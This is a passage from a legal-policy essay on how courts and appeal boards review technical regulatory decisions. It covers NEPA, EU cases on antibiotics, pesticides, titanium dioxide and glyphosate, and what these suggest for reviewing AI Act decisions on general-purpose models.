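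CEQ's replacement, published in the Federal Register (1986), required agencies to say what information was missing and why it mattered, summarise the credible scientific evidence, including responsible opposing views, and evaluate the possible harm by generally accepted methods. Agencies still had to consider unlikely catastrophes if credible evidence supported the analysis and it was not "pure conjecture". CEQ stopped requiring them to state a probability, though it encouraged them to do so when the figure was fairly reliable. Dropping the requirement was a mistake, because a description of a disaster is most misleading when readers cannot tell how likely it is.

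The Supreme Court accepted the replacement in the ski resort case, holding that NEPA itself does not require a worst-case analysis. *Robertson v. Methow Valley Citizens Council and the New "Worst Case Analysis"*, a law review note, finds it ironic that the *Exxon Valdez* had spilled more than ten million gallons of oil in Alaska five weeks earlier. But tankers had run aground before, so the new rule would also have required an agency to consider a large spill. The two rules differ more on harms with little evidence either way, such as cancer from the herbicides. The old rule required an agency to write about these harms, while the new one often allowed it to dismiss them as conjecture. In 2025, CEQ withdrew all its NEPA regulations and left agencies to rely on their own procedures.

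### Impact assessments for algorithms

The AI Now Institute, a research group then based at New York University, adapted the idea to software in *Algorithmic Impact Assessments* (Reisman, Schultz and colleagues, 2018). Under its proposal, a public agency would assess an automated decision system for bias and other harms before buying it. The agency would publish the assessment, invite public comments and give outside researchers access to the system. People could challenge an assessment they thought inadequate.

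In *An Institutional View of Algorithmic Impact Assessments* (2021), law professor Andrew Selbst considers what would happen if the law required private companies to write such assessments. He observes that only the company knows enough about its system to do the work, so it will have considerable discretion. He expects companies' concern about profits and lawsuits to weaken any effort to make them reconsider a design. But he thinks the assessments could still teach regulators how companies build and test their systems, even if compliance is patchy.

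Canada has required impact assessments for many federal systems since 2020. A department that wants to automate all or part of a decision about a person or business fills in a questionnaire about the risks and its precautions. The resulting score places the system at one of four impact levels, and the department must publish the result. Higher levels bring stricter duties, such as outside review or a human making the final decision. In this respect the Canadian system is stronger than NEPA, which attaches no duties to a finding of serious harm. But the department scores its own system, and nobody has to invite the public to comment first.

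Compliance is hard to judge. In 2024 Joanna Redden and colleagues at Western University in Ontario listed 303 automated tools that Canadian government bodies had used or tried, when the government had published only about 18 assessments. Many of the tools probably fell outside the rule, because they made no decisions about anyone or predated it. A New York City law that requires employers to publish bias audits of automated hiring tools has a similar problem. In *Null Compliance* (2024), Wright and colleagues checked 391 employers and found 18 audits. The law lets employers decide whether their tools are covered, so the researchers could not tell which of the others were breaking it. Neither study measured whether writing an assessment had improved a system.

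### A worst-case section for an AI model

If a regulator had to publish an impact statement before approving the release of a powerful AI model, the statement should include a worst-case section, because rare and severe harms are a large part of the reason for wanting a statement. Under CEQ's 1986 wording, the regulator could leave out a harm that has never happened by arguing that there was too little evidence for it.

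CEQ's objection that a worst case has no natural limit is a good one, but the regulator could meet it by choosing a few scenarios in advance, such as criminals stealing the model or a user trying to make a biological weapon. For each, the statement would set out what would have to go wrong, the evidence for each step, and which safeguard should stop it. It would also give a range of probabilities, or explain why nobody could estimate one. Critics could add a scenario if they offered evidence for some of its steps, much as people who propose an alternative must support it under *Vermont Yankee*.

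The statute would have to say expressly that harm caused by a model's users counts. Otherwise, the regulator could cite the railway case and treat an attack carried out with the model as a separate project.

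## Antibiotics, pesticides and titanium dioxide: review by the EU courts

The railway ruling left American agencies largely free to decide how deeply to study a project. EU judges also give authorities wide discretion over technical decisions and annul those decisions only for a manifest error of assessment. But since a 1991 dispute over a microscope, the judges have expected authorities with that much discretion to take more care over how they decide.

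### The university's microscope

The Technical University of Munich imported a Japanese electron microscope for its chemistry, biology and geology departments. EU law exempted such instruments from customs duty unless a European manufacturer made one of equivalent scientific value. German customs demanded DM 31,110 in duty, and in 1983 the European Commission decided that a Philips microscope was equivalent. The university sued in Germany, where the Federal Finance Court asked the Court of Justice whether the Commission's decision was valid. The German judges doubted that reviewing the decision only for manifest errors protected the university well enough.

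In *Technische Universität München v Hauptzollamt München-Mitte* (1991), the European Court of Justice accepted that the Commission needed discretion over complex technical questions, but held that this made the rights of the people affected "of even more fundamental importance". An institution must examine every relevant aspect of a case carefully and impartially, let the person concerned put their case, and give adequate reasons. Otherwise a court cannot check whether the institution had the facts on which its use of discretion was supposed to depend.

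The Commission had done none of this. It admitted that it always followed its group of experts because it had no other information about the instruments. But nothing showed that these experts knew the university's fields or had consulted anyone who did. The university knew best what it needed the microscope for, but could not address the experts or comment on their material. The Commission's reasons only repeated the wording of an earlier decision, so the university could not tell whether the comparison was wrong.

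The judges enforced proper procedure without reassessing the science, as Judge Bazelon had wanted American judges to do before *Vermont Yankee*. They did not annul any decision on the ground that the Philips microscope was worse.

### The ban on virginiamycin

Farmers used to give animals small amounts of the antibiotic virginiamycin to make them grow faster. Bacteria that resist virginiamycin may also resist streptogramins, related drugs that doctors use to treat some human infections. Denmark banned the additive because it feared that resistance would pass from animals to people.

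The Commission asked its Scientific Committee for Animal Nutrition for an opinion. In July 1998 the committee concluded that virginiamycin posed no immediate risk to public health in Denmark and that the Danish data did not justify a ban. It wanted figures for how much resistance passed from livestock to people before a full risk assessment was made. Denmark then sent a study on live rats with new evidence of transfer, but the committee replied that the study added nothing new.

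In December 1998 the Council, made up of ministers from the member states, banned virginiamycin and three other antibiotics in feed anyway. It relied on the precautionary principle, which lets EU authorities act against a risk before scientists have established it. According to Times Higher Education, the World Health Organisation and other bodies had recommended ending the practice, but nobody had proved that it caused resistance in humans.

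Pfizer, the world's only producer of virginiamycin, sued. The Court of First Instance (1999), the lower EU court now called the General Court, refused to suspend the ban because economic interests could not outweigh public health. In September 2002 it upheld the ban in *Pfizer Animal Health v Council*.

According to Segnana (2002), in *The Precautionary Principle*, the judges required the Council to obtain as thorough an assessment as the available science allowed, covering both the probability and the severity of harm, from experts who were excellent, independent and transparent. The Council did not have to prove that the risk was real or how serious it would be, but it could not take "a purely hypothetical approach to the risk", based on conjecture that nobody had checked scientifically. After the assessment, the Council could decide how much risk society should accept. It could not insist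 on zero risk, because nobody can prove that a feed additive will never do harm.

The committee's request for figures resembles the US Supreme Court's complaint that OSHA never said how large the benzene risk was. The EU judges thought the ban could go ahead without such figures. They stressed that resistance to antibiotics is virtually irreversible, so an authority that waited for proof might act too late.

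Pfizer's best argument was that the Council had overruled its own scientists. The judges replied that the scientific committee only gave advice, and its members had scientific authority but no political responsibility. An institution may reject such advice, but it must give specific reasons and compare its findings with those in the opinion. Those reasons must be "of a scientific level at least commensurate with that of the opinion".

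The Council passed this test partly by using the committee's own analysis while rejecting its conclusion. It also had a different question to consider. The committee wrote about an immediate risk in Denmark, where doctors did not yet use streptogramins on people, whereas the Council had to consider the whole EU over a longer period, in which doctors might need every antibiotic they could get. This difference was a convincing reason to depart from the committee's opinion without claiming that the scientists had made a mistake.

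The judges were more lenient about the rat study, although the institutions had no proper scientific opinion on it. They held that the committee's brief reply did not count as one, because it gave no reasons and did not follow the committee's own procedure. The national officials who had also looked at the study were not independent. An authority may remove an additive without such an opinion only in exceptional circumstances, but the judges found them here because the institutions already knew enough to assess the study.

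In the parallel *Alpharma* case, the Commission had banned another of the four antibiotics, bacitracin zinc, without ever consulting the committee about it. The judges upheld that ban too, since the Commission could rely on opinions about the other drugs and on general reports about resistance. Segnana approves of this leniency, but it makes the requirement for expert advice look weaker than the judgment's language suggests, because an authority can usually find some opinion about a similar product.

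### Forecasts and evidence in a merger case

A case about drinks packaging made the meaning of "manifest error" more precise. Agence Europe's *European Commission loses appeal for annulment of Court of First Instance ruling* (2005) recounts that Tetra Laval, the world leader in drinks cartons, wanted to merge with Sidel, a French maker of equipment for plastic bottles. The Commission blocked the merger, predicting that by 2005 Tetra would use its power over carton customers to make them buy Sidel's machines, through tied sales, loyalty rebates and prices below cost. The lower court annulled the decision, and the Commission complained on appeal that the judges had taken over its role.

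In *Commission of the European Communities v Tetra Laval BV* (2005), the European Court of Justice agreed that the Commission had discretion over economic assessments but rejected the appeal. A court must still ask:

- Is the evidence factually accurate, reliable and consistent?
- Does it include everything the authority needed to take into account?
- Can it support the conclusion the authority drew from it?

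The Commission's treatment of bottle-making machines failed the last of these. Its forecast depended partly on a separate market for machines that make bottles for juice and similar drinks, but its own decision accepted that most such machines were generic. It gave the example of a combined machine that a juice producer could not use because it was designed for fizzy drinks. The lower court answered that this example showed little about the basic bottle-making machines, which could still be used for several products after a buyer had customised them.

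The judges thought good evidence especially important for this type of forecast, because the chain of cause and effect was long and "dimly discernible". The Commission had to consider what incentives Tetra had to adopt the feared tactics and what would discourage it, including the illegality of some of them. The Commission did not have to work out how likely Tetra was to be caught or what the penalties would be, because the judges considered that too speculative.

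Under the merger law in *Tetra Laval*, the Commission must allow a deal unless it shows that the deal will harm competition, whereas under the precautionary principle in *Pfizer*, it may restrict a product while the harm remains uncertain. The list of questions still applies to both. A health authority can act on incomplete science, as long as it uses all the relevant science it has and does not claim more than the studies can support.

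### Pesticides that harm bees

In 2013 the Commission restricted three neonicotinoids, insecticides that farmers often apply to seeds, after beekeepers reported heavy colony losses. The European Food Safety Authority, the EU's scientific adviser on food and pesticides, had found high risks to bees from some uses and too little data to assess others. Bayer and Syngenta challenged the restrictions, and Syngenta asked for at least €367.9 million in compensation, according to Agence Europe's *General Court stresses principle of precaution to justify restrictions*. Greenpeace intervened in both cases to provide evidence, according to its *Bayer and Syngenta lose court cases against 2013 partial neonicotinoid ban*.

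The manufacturers lost in the General Court in 2018. The court placed the burden of proof on the Commission because the Commission was reopening approvals it had already given. But the Commission only needed solid evidence that raised reasonable doubts about whether the insecticides still met the approval criteria, which the EU had made much stricter on risks to bees. The Court of Justice dismissed Bayer's appeal in 2021.

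On the same day in 2018, BASF won most of its case about fipronil, another insecticide that the Commission had restricted in 2013 to protect bees. The General Court of the European Union's *The General Court confirms the validity of the restrictions* (2018) explains that the Commission had acted without a prior impact assessment. The Commission's own guidelines on the precautionary principle required it to examine the costs and benefits of acting and of not acting. Officials could have done this without a formal report, by finding out the likely benefits and harms of the restrictions and taking them into account. The judges accepted that officials had done so for the neonicotinoids, but the Commission could not show that they had done so for fipronil.

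So the court struck down fipronil's restrictions without finding the insecticide safe for bees. The requirement is much lighter than the step-by-step calculation that Judge Smith demanded for asbestos, and an authority could meet it in a few pages. BASF gained little in practice. Agri-Pulse's *European court backs neonicotinoid restrictions* reported that farmers would notice no difference, because the company had already decided not to renew fipronil's registration as a seed treatment.

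### Titanium dioxide and the density of dust

Titanium dioxide is a white pigment found in paint, toys and medicines. In 2016 the French health and safety agency proposed that the EU classify it as a presumed cause of cancer when inhaled. The risk assessment committee of the European Chemicals Agency preferred the weaker category of "suspected" carcinogen. In 2019 the Commission adopted that category for powders in which at least 1 per cent of the particles measured 10 micrometres or less. Manufacturers and users of the pigment sued.

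Much depended on the Heinrich study, in which rats that breathed titanium dioxide developed lung tumours. Certain cells in the lungs clear away dust. If a study overloads those cells, the quantity of dust alone may cause tumours, and the result is less useful for judging the substance. The committee therefore calculated how much of the cells' volume the dust had filled.

The committee calculated the dust's volume from its mass, using the density of solid titanium dioxide particles. But very small particles clump together with gaps between them. If the clumps are half as dense as the solid, the same mass of dust takes up twice the volume. The committee might therefore have underestimated the overload and trusted a study it should have discounted.

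The General Court annulled the classification in 2022. It held that the standard density was wrong for particles that clump, and that the Commission had made a manifest error by relying on the study. It added that the law covered only substances with an "intrinsic property" to cause cancer, and that the tumours came from particles accumulating in the lungs.

France and the Commission appealed. Advocate General Ćapeta, who advised the Court of Justice on the case, thought they should win. *Titanium Dioxide* (Kila, 2025) quotes her remark that "(t)he courts are not scientists and cannot become scientists". She thought the committee knew about clumping and chose the standard density anyway. She conceded that it had not clearly explained why, but wrote that a poor explanation does not prove that it overlooked clumping. She would have let judges reject the Commission's scientific choice only if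 it was "scientifically impossible".

According to the Court of Justice of the European Union's *The Court of Justice upholds the annulment of the classification* (2025), the judges agreed that the General Court had gone too far, because choosing the right density required a scientific assessment. They upheld the annulment anyway, because the committee had failed to take all the relevant factors into account. Kila quotes their requirement that EU authorities be able to show that they "actually exercised their discretion". Nothing in the committee's opinion showed that it had considered clumping when it chose the density, and scientific uncertainty did not excuse the omission.

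This distinction is less sharp than the judges suggest, because a court cannot call clumping a relevant factor without some view about how dust behaves in a lung. But it matters to the authority that has to decide again. If the General Court's reasoning had stood, the committee would have had to use a lower density. Under the final ruling, it could in principle return to the standard density if it explained why.

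The ruling also blurs the distinction between missing reasons and wrong reasons. Ćapeta kept the two separate and found only that the explanation could have been better. The judges inferred from the committee's silence that it had not properly considered the point. Their approach is stricter on authorities, but hers would have let an authority defend almost any unexplained choice by saying its scientists were aware of the problem.

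By contrast, *EU court overturns titanium dioxide classification*, from the campaign group foodwatch, called the outcome a setback for public health and accused industry of withholding information about the smallest particles. The judgment removed the warning label but did not declare the powder harmless. RIVM (2025), the Dutch public health institute, points out that the judgment also did not settle what an "intrinsic property" is, so a new classification could fail on that ground.

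### The Commission's powers over AI models

Since 2 August 2026 the Commission has been able to enforce the AI Act's rules on general-purpose models, mostly through its AI Office. Articles 91 to 93 and 101 of the Act give it four powers:

| Power | When the Commission may use it | What it must state or do |
|---|---|---|
| Request documents and information | To check whether a developer complies | State the legal basis, purpose, information wanted, deadline and possible fines |
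| Evaluate a model, with access to it and if necessary its source code | If the information is insufficient, or to investigate a systemic risk | State the legal basis, purpose, reasons, deadline and possible fines |
| Require safeguards, or restrict, withdraw or recall a model | Where "necessary and appropriate" | State the exact grounds and hear the developer first, unless the matter is too urgent |
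| Fine a developer up to 3 per cent of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher | For an intentional or negligent breach | Send preliminary findings, hear the developer, then give a reasoned decision |

No use of these powers appears to have become public yet, though the Commission could send a request for information without announcing it. Developers also have until August 2027 to comply with the Act for models already on the market before August 2025.

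Under the Act, the Commission may demand safeguards against a systemic risk only after an evaluation has raised a "serious and substantiated concern". The next line of the same article lets it take the most drastic measure, restricting or recalling a model, without repeating that condition. A developer would argue that a recall needs at least as much evidence as a safeguard, and the general EU rule that measures must be proportionate supports that argument.

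Judges would probably review a restriction for manifest error, using the questions from *Tetra Laval*. Like the packaging decision, the restriction would rest on a forecast with several uncertain steps. The Commission would also want to rely on the precautionary principle. The Act's definition of systemic risk includes harm to public health and safety, so the *Pfizer* approach fits a model that might help someone cause an epidemic. It is less clear whether that approach also covers risks to elections or financial markets, and no court has decided this.

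The Court of Justice would scrutinise fines more closely, because the Act lets it cancel, reduce or increase them. Competition law is the nearest guide for requests for information. In 2016 the Court annulled a request that the Commission had sent to the cement maker HeidelbergCement, because the reasons given were too vague for an investigation that had been running for years. A request to an AI developer that cited only "possible systemic risks" could fail in the same way.

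The developer could go to the General Court to challenge a decision addressed to it, but it could not first appeal to a specialist board, as companies can with some EU agencies. Its right to sue over a mere "request" might be disputed, but judges would probably treat a request as binding because ignoring one can lead to a fine.

Other people would find it much harder to sue. Pfizer could challenge a general regulation because the ban had cut short a procedure for renewing the company's own authorisation, in which it had rights. A business that had built its product on a recalled model would be one of many customers affected in the same way. Companies that build on a model may complain to the AI Office about its developer, but the Act does not expressly require the Office to answer. A campaign group might be allowed to intervene in someone else's case, as Greenpeace did, but only if the developer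 had sued.

If the Commission restricts a model because of a test result, its file should address every known weakness in that test. Suppose evaluators find that a model gives useful help with making a pathogen, and the developer objects that the test questions had leaked into the model's training data. The Commission may reject the objection, but it should record who examined it, what they checked and why the result still holds. At least one examiner should understand laboratory biology, since an expert in machine learning may be no better able to judge the answers than the Commission's experts were to judge a geologist's microscope.

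## Boards of appeal in EU agencies: review by technical specialists

EU judges overturn complex technical decisions only for manifest error, so a company has little chance of persuading a court that an authority got the science wrong. Several EU agencies therefore have a board of appeal that includes technical experts as well as lawyers. The board belongs to the agency but decides independently of it, and a company must normally appeal to the board before it can sue. These boards come close to the specialised courts that Judge Leventhal suggested in the leaded petrol case for disputes too technical for ordinary judges.

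### An electricity cable between England and France

Aquind, a British company, planned an undersea power cable to France. EU rules restrict how the owner of such a cable may spend the money it earns when traders want more capacity than the cable has. In May 2017 Aquind asked for an exemption. The French and British regulators could not agree, so they passed the request to the EU's Agency for the Cooperation of Energy Regulators (ACER).

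ACER refused the exemption in June 2018. It accepted that Aquind met every condition except the requirement that the project be so risky that nobody would invest without an exemption. The cable was then on an EU list of priority projects, so Aquind could have asked the regulators to share its costs between countries. Aquind had not asked, and ACER said it could not be certain that such support was unavailable.

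ACER's board of appeal heard five experts Aquind had invited and upheld the refusal two months after the appeal. The board reasoned that it should look only for manifest error, as the courts do. In *Aquind v ACER* (2020), the General Court annulled the board's decision, and ACER appealed.

The Court of Justice of the European Union dismissed ACER's appeal in March 2023. The law that set up ACER did not limit its board of appeal to looking for manifest errors, and the board's members must have experience in the energy sector, so they can examine a technical assessment in full. If the board and then a court looked only for manifest errors, the company would get a "limited review of a limited review", and nobody outside the agency's staff would have examined whether the assessment was right.

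Aquind won its legal argument but never got the exemption. In October 2019, while the case was pending, the Commission left the cable off its new list of priority projects. The two regulators therefore stopped considering Aquind's earlier application for cost-sharing. ACER had refused the exemption because cost-sharing might be available, but in May 2020 its staff said they could not see how to revisit the refusal.

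The General Court ruled in November 2020, six weeks before EU law stopped applying to the United Kingdom. When the board reopened the case, it held that the exemption rules no longer covered future cables between Britain and the EU, and that it had no power to decide. Aquind challenged that decision too and lost in February 2023. Three weeks later, the Court of Justice confirmed that the board's original review had been too limited.

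Aquind also claimed damages, including lost profits of more than £130 million a year from electricity transmission alone. The General Court (2025) noted that the Court of Justice had ruled only on how closely the board should have reviewed ACER's decision, not on whether ACER misread the exemption rules. An Advocate General had agreed with ACER's reading, so any mistake was not serious enough for compensation. Aquind has appealed, according to MLex's *Aquind appeals ACER's interconnector exemption refusal to EU's top court*.

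Aquind might also have lost after a full review in 2018, but it would have had a proper answer two years before Brexit took effect. The board had only two months to decide, which may have made a light review attractive. EU legislators have since extended the limit to four months.

### The European Chemicals Agency's board

The European Chemicals Agency (ECHA) has had a board of appeal since 2009. Three members normally hear a case. At least one must be legally qualified, and at least one must have a scientific or technical degree and substantial experience of assessing or managing chemical risks. Members serve for five years, renewable once, and may not do other work for ECHA, take instructions, or sit in a case in which they have a personal interest.

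A company has three months to appeal and pays a fee. ECHA's director can correct the decision within 30 days if the appeal is well founded. Otherwise the board hears both sides, usually in writing and then at a hearing. The appeal has suspensive effect, meaning the company need not comply with the disputed decision while the appeal is pending. The law sets no deadline for the board's decision.

If the company wins, the board may exercise any power ECHA had, so it can replace ECHA's decision with its own, unlike a court that annuls a decision. It may instead send the case back to ECHA, which must then follow the board's reasoning unless circumstances change.

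### Tests on a rubber additive

Benpat is a chemical that keeps tyres and pipes from deteriorating in light and air. Manufacturers registered between 1,000 and 10,000 tonnes of it a year. German officials, who evaluated it for the EU, suspected that it was toxic, persisted in the environment and built up in living things. In October 2015, with the unanimous agreement of a committee of member states, ECHA told the companies to test how quickly it breaks down in surface water. If that test didn't settle whether it was persistent, they had to test it in sediment as well.

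Two companies appealed. The board upheld the water test but cancelled the sediment test because ECHA had not shown a realistic possibility that it would produce useful results. Benpat tends to move out of the water and bind to sediment in a form that chemists can't extract. A laboratory that measured less benpat might therefore be unable to tell whether the chemical had broken down or was still in the sediment. The board also replaced the companies' strict duty to identify what benpat breaks down into with a duty to make reasonable efforts.

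Germany sued, arguing that the board could check only procedure because national experts had agreed on the science. In *Germany v ECHA* (2019), the General Court held that the board had the expertise to judge scientific evidence and that its review could go further than a court's. If the board could not consider the science, a company with a purely scientific complaint would have no effective remedy, because a court would review only the board's decision and could not fault the board for ignoring something outside its powers.

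The same day, the General Court ruled on the opposite argument, made by BASF Grenzach, which had to supply more data on the antibacterial triclosan. The company argued that the board should have evaluated the chemical afresh. According to ECHA's *For the first time, the General Court rules on decisions*, the court held that the board did not have to do this and should mainly limit itself to the arguments the company raises. A board can therefore find that ECHA failed to justify a test without deciding whether the chemical is dangerous. Before replacing a decision, the board must also consider whether to send the case back so that the member states can agree on a new one.

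Germany reasonably worried that hard-to-study substances would escape testing altogether. The General Court answered that the board had objected to a specific problem that ECHA had failed to address, not to the test's difficulty or to the uncertainty of all experiments. ECHA could have met the objection by explaining how a laboratory would separate bound benpat from benpat that had broken down, if that was possible.

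Similar disputes arise over animal tests. In September 2018 the board annulled a decision on another chemical, which had required a reproductive toxicity study in rats and a soil test (Lexgo, *ECHA Board of Appeal annuls ECHA's decision on substance evaluation*, 2018). Whether a test can produce useful results is particularly important in these disputes, because a badly chosen study kills animals as well as costing money.

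### The filter on further appeals

The board hears few cases. According to ECHA, the board received 17 appeals and closed 17 in the year to mid-2016. By 2018 it had adopted more than 100 decisions, supported by nine registry staff, five of them lawyers. In 2021 its chairman reported that companies were still appealing a relatively high proportion of decisions on substance evaluation. These figures do not include how often companies win, which would help to show whether the board is too close to ECHA or too ready to overrule it.

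A company that loses before the board can go to the General Court. The losing party there could once appeal to the Court of Justice on points of law without permission. The European Parliament and Council (2019) changed this by adding Article 58a to the Court's Statute. Appeals in cases from the boards of four EU agencies and offices, including ECHA, now proceed only if the Court of Justice agrees to hear them. It does so when an appeal raises an issue significant for the unity, consistency or development of EU law. A 2024 reform extended this requirement to six more boards, including ACER's.

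The European Parliament's *Statute of the Court of Justice* justifies the filter on the ground that a board and the General Court have already considered these cases. But the General Court reviewed the board's view of the sediment test only for manifest error, so the board was the last body that could examine the evidence fully. The Court of Justice would not have re-examined the science even without the filter. The filter also makes it harder for the losing party to correct a legal mistake in the General Court's review, unless the mistake matters beyond the case.

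ACER's appeal in *Aquind* would need permission today, and would probably get it because it raised a general question about how boards work. An appeal about whether a board had overlooked a particular study would probably not get permission.

The board's own reasons must also be good enough for a court to review. In September 2024 the General Court annulled a decision by ACER's board on how European countries share the cost of relieving congested power lines. IEU Monitoring (2024) reports that the board had not adequately explained its choice of method for identifying which electricity flows caused the congestion. Neither the judges nor the companies and regulators affected could tell why the board had chosen that method.

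### Independence, expertise, delay and access

ECHA's management board appoints the members of the board of appeal and treats the appeal board as accountable to it, though removing a member early requires a Commission decision. Members therefore have a reason to avoid embarrassing the agency, particularly if they want a second term. The appeal board still overruled ECHA on benpat, where every member state had agreed with the agency. ACER's appeal board is more worrying because it has more than once made the mistake of choosing to defer, although its members were qualified to look further. In 2023 the General Court found that a Polish gas network operator's complaint about the scope and intensity of the board's review was manifestly well founded.

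The board's small size is a harder problem. A single technically qualified member may know how chemicals behave in rivers but little about reproductive toxicity in rats. Germany also objected that two members without technical qualifications could outvote the third and override a committee of experts, which the rules allow. The board limits this danger by asking whether ECHA has justified its decision, since a lawyer can notice an unanswered objection. But someone still has to judge whether an answer is scientifically adequate. Recruiting more experts would help only if enough of them had never worked for the agency or the companies that appeal.

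Appeals also delay tests that may reveal a danger. The benpat companies appealed in December 2015, and the board ruled in September 2017. ECHA had wanted the results by April 2018, but the board's new deadline was March 2020. In the nearly two years between those deadlines, companies could keep selling a chemical that officials suspected of harming the environment. *Advancing REACH* (2021), a study published by the German environment agency (Umweltbundesamt), considered tighter deadlines, interim orders by the board, and a narrower review as possible reforms. Tighter deadlines and interim orders would reduce the harm from delay, but a narrower review would also give up much of what makes the board useful.

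The most serious objection is that only the company that receives the decision, and anyone else whom it concerns directly and individually, can appeal. A manufacturer can object that ECHA asked for too many tests, but a neighbour of its factory can rarely object that ECHA asked for too few. Other groups may be able to join someone else's case. The campaign group Cruelty Free Europe supported the fragrance and cosmetics supplier Symrise before the General Court (2023) when Symrise challenged, unsuccessfully, a demand for animal tests on a sunscreen ingredient. A campaign group that wanted more testing would have had to support ECHA, and could not have asked for anything ECHA had decided not to require.

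If this one-sided access means that every appellant argues the agency demanded too much, the board will over time develop detailed rules about excessive demands and hardly any about inadequate ones. Agency staff who want to avoid losing appeals will then tend to ask for less.

### A board for model evaluations

No board of appeal covers the AI Office, and creating one would raise a legal difficulty because the Office is part of the Commission. Article 263 TFEU allows a law that sets up an EU agency to add special conditions for challenging the agency's decisions in court, and ECHA's founding law uses this to make companies appeal to the board first. That part of the article does not mention the Commission, so legislators would probably have to give decisions on model evaluations to a separate agency or make appeals to the board optional for developers.

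A useful board would need a majority of technical members, including people who have designed and run capability tests. For each case it should add a specialist in the alleged harm, such as a virologist or a network security expert. Members should have no shares in AI developers and should not have advised on the evaluation in dispute, which would exclude some of the experts on the Act's scientific panel. Someone other than the AI Office should appoint the board's members.

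The board would need access to the model and the test results, and the power to order a further test. If the Office relied on an evaluation that could not distinguish a model's inability to do something from its refusal, the board should be able to say so and specify a better test. It should normally decide within weeks, because the model might be obsolete after a delay like the one over benpat. An appeal should not automatically suspend a restriction on a dangerous model, though the board could suspend one that looked plainly unjustified. The scientific panel should be able to appeal when the Office rejects its warning, so that the board also hears from people who think a model is more dangerous than the Office does.

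## Glyphosate studies: trade secrets in a public record

A board of appeal can read the studies behind an agency's decision, but outsiders often cannot, because the companies that paid for the studies treat them as secrets. In 2019 the General Court ruled that the European Food Safety Authority (EFSA) had wrongly withheld parts of unpublished industry studies on glyphosate, one of the most widely used weedkillers in the EU. By then the EU had renewed glyphosate's approval.

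### The requests

In March 2015 the World Health Organization's cancer agency classified glyphosate as "probably carcinogenic to humans". That November, EFSA published its conclusion that glyphosate was unlikely to cause cancer in people. EFSA attributed the difference partly to studies the cancer agency had not assessed. Many of these were unpublished company studies, so outside scientists could not check whether they supported EFSA's conclusion.

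Four members of the European Parliament asked EFSA for the evidence on glyphosate in March 2016, according to the EU General Court's judgment in *Hautala and Others v European Food Safety Authority* (2019). EFSA said the request covered about 1,500 studies. The members narrowed it to the studies on cancer, 75 of which were unpublished. EFSA released the raw data and tables of results but withheld the sections that described the methods and discussed the results. The members sued over the 12 studies they considered most important, all on rats or mice.

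In 2014 Anthony Tweedale, a Brussels resident, asked the European Food Safety Authority (EFSA) for two studies on pregnant rabbits. Regulators had used them to calculate how much glyphosate a person can safely eat every day for life, according to the EU General Court's *Tweedale v EFSA* (2019). They divided the highest dose with no observed harm, 50 milligrams per kilogram of body weight a day, by a safety factor of 100 to get a limit of 0.5. The old limit was 0.3, so the new one allowed more glyphosate in food. EFSA refused to release either study, but handed over the raw data and results in October 2017, three years after Tweedale sued.

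EFSA argued that full disclosure would reveal the companies' scientific know-how and how they put an application together, and that the companies had invested heavily in the studies. It also thought the released data were enough for anyone to check its work. That is doubtful, because a table of tumours does not show how a laboratory dosed its animals or why its scientists dismissed a tumour as chance.

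### The rule on emissions

EU institutions must normally withhold a document if releasing it would harm a company's commercial interests, unless an overriding public interest requires disclosure. A 2006 regulation presumes that the public interest outweighs any commercial harm when the information "relates to emissions into the environment", so institutions do not weigh the two. Both cases therefore depended on whether a laboratory study of rats or rabbits counts as information about emissions.

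EFSA said that the studies did not relate to emissions into the environment, because the laboratories had given the animals far higher doses than people encounter. The General Court disagreed in both cases on 7 March 2019. Farmers release glyphosate into the environment whenever they use it, and the Court of Justice had already held that the public must be able to check whether an authority assessed such releases and their effects correctly. The General Court noted that the studies were meant to find out whether glyphosate harms people. If the doses had nothing to do with human exposure, it added, EFSA would have based its conclusions about people on purely hypothetical data.

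This is a good answer to EFSA, but it stretches the word "emissions". The Court of Justice had said that the rule does not normally cover tests at doses well above those used in practice. The General Court avoided this limit by describing the animal studies as a way to find the effects under the worst realistic conditions. By that reasoning, the rule would cover almost any toxicity study of a pesticide.

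EFSA said the ruling was important because it "provides orientation" on public access to documents, according to FeedNavigator's *EU court overturns EFSA decision to withhold unpublished studies* (2019). The ruling came 15 months after the December 2017 renewal, too late for critics to use the withheld sections against it. In 2023 the Commission renewed the approval again, for ten years.

### Publication by default

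EU legislators changed the system three months after the rulings, partly in response to a citizens' petition to ban glyphosate. For applications made since 27 March 2021, *Regulation (EU) 2019/1381* (2019) requires EFSA to publish the supporting studies once it has accepted an application as valid, even if nobody requests them.

A company that wants to keep information secret must submit a complete version of its submission with the secret items marked, and a public version that shows where it has removed them. For each item, it must give a reason that EFSA can verify and show that disclosure could significantly harm its interests. Only certain kinds of information qualify, such as manufacturing methods, suppliers, market shares and exact composition. Manufacturing methods and composition lose their protection if they are relevant to safety.

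EFSA normally has ten weeks to decide on these claims and must give reasons, though national authorities decide claims about new pesticide substances. The company can ask EFSA to reconsider and then go to court. Other people have no part in this procedure but can still request the withheld material under the older access rules, as Tweedale did. The regulation also required the Commission to consider by March 2026 whether a board of appeal should hear these disputes.

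Publication does not entitle a competitor to use a study in its own application, which removes much of the commercial harm, at least within the EU. The regulation also requires companies to register a study when they commission it, and EFSA will not accept an application that omits a registered study without a good reason. Otherwise a company could commission five studies and submit only the best two, and publication would not reveal the other three.

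### Medicines

PTC Therapeutics makes Translarna, a medicine for a muscle-wasting disease. Another drug company asked the European Medicines Agency (EMA) for a clinical study report from PTC's application, according to cep's *Third party Access to Documents of the EU Medicines Agency*. The EMA agreed to release it with some passages removed. PTC sued, arguing that the EMA had to presume the entire report confidential. The lower court ruled against PTC, but an Advocate General recommended setting that ruling aside.

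PTC lost. The Court of Justice of the European Union's *The Court confirms the right of access to documents* (2020) explains that an agency may presume a type of document is confidential but does not have to. PTC should have told the EMA which passages were sensitive and how releasing them would foreseeably harm the company. The judges disregarded witness statements that PTC submitted after the EMA's decision, much as American judges disregard an agency's post hoc reasons.

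PTC could have kept a passage secret by proving specific harm. The pesticide companies could not have done so under the emissions rule, however great the harm. The test for medicines is fairer to companies with real secrets, but officials must examine a long report passage by passage, which they don't have to do under a blanket rule.

### Property and disclosure in the United States

Monsanto, which made glyphosate, had been in a similar dispute in the United States decades earlier. American pesticide law let EPA publish some of a company's safety data and use the data to assess competitors' applications. Monsanto had spent more than $23 million on such data and argued that EPA was taking its property without compensation, which the Constitution forbids.

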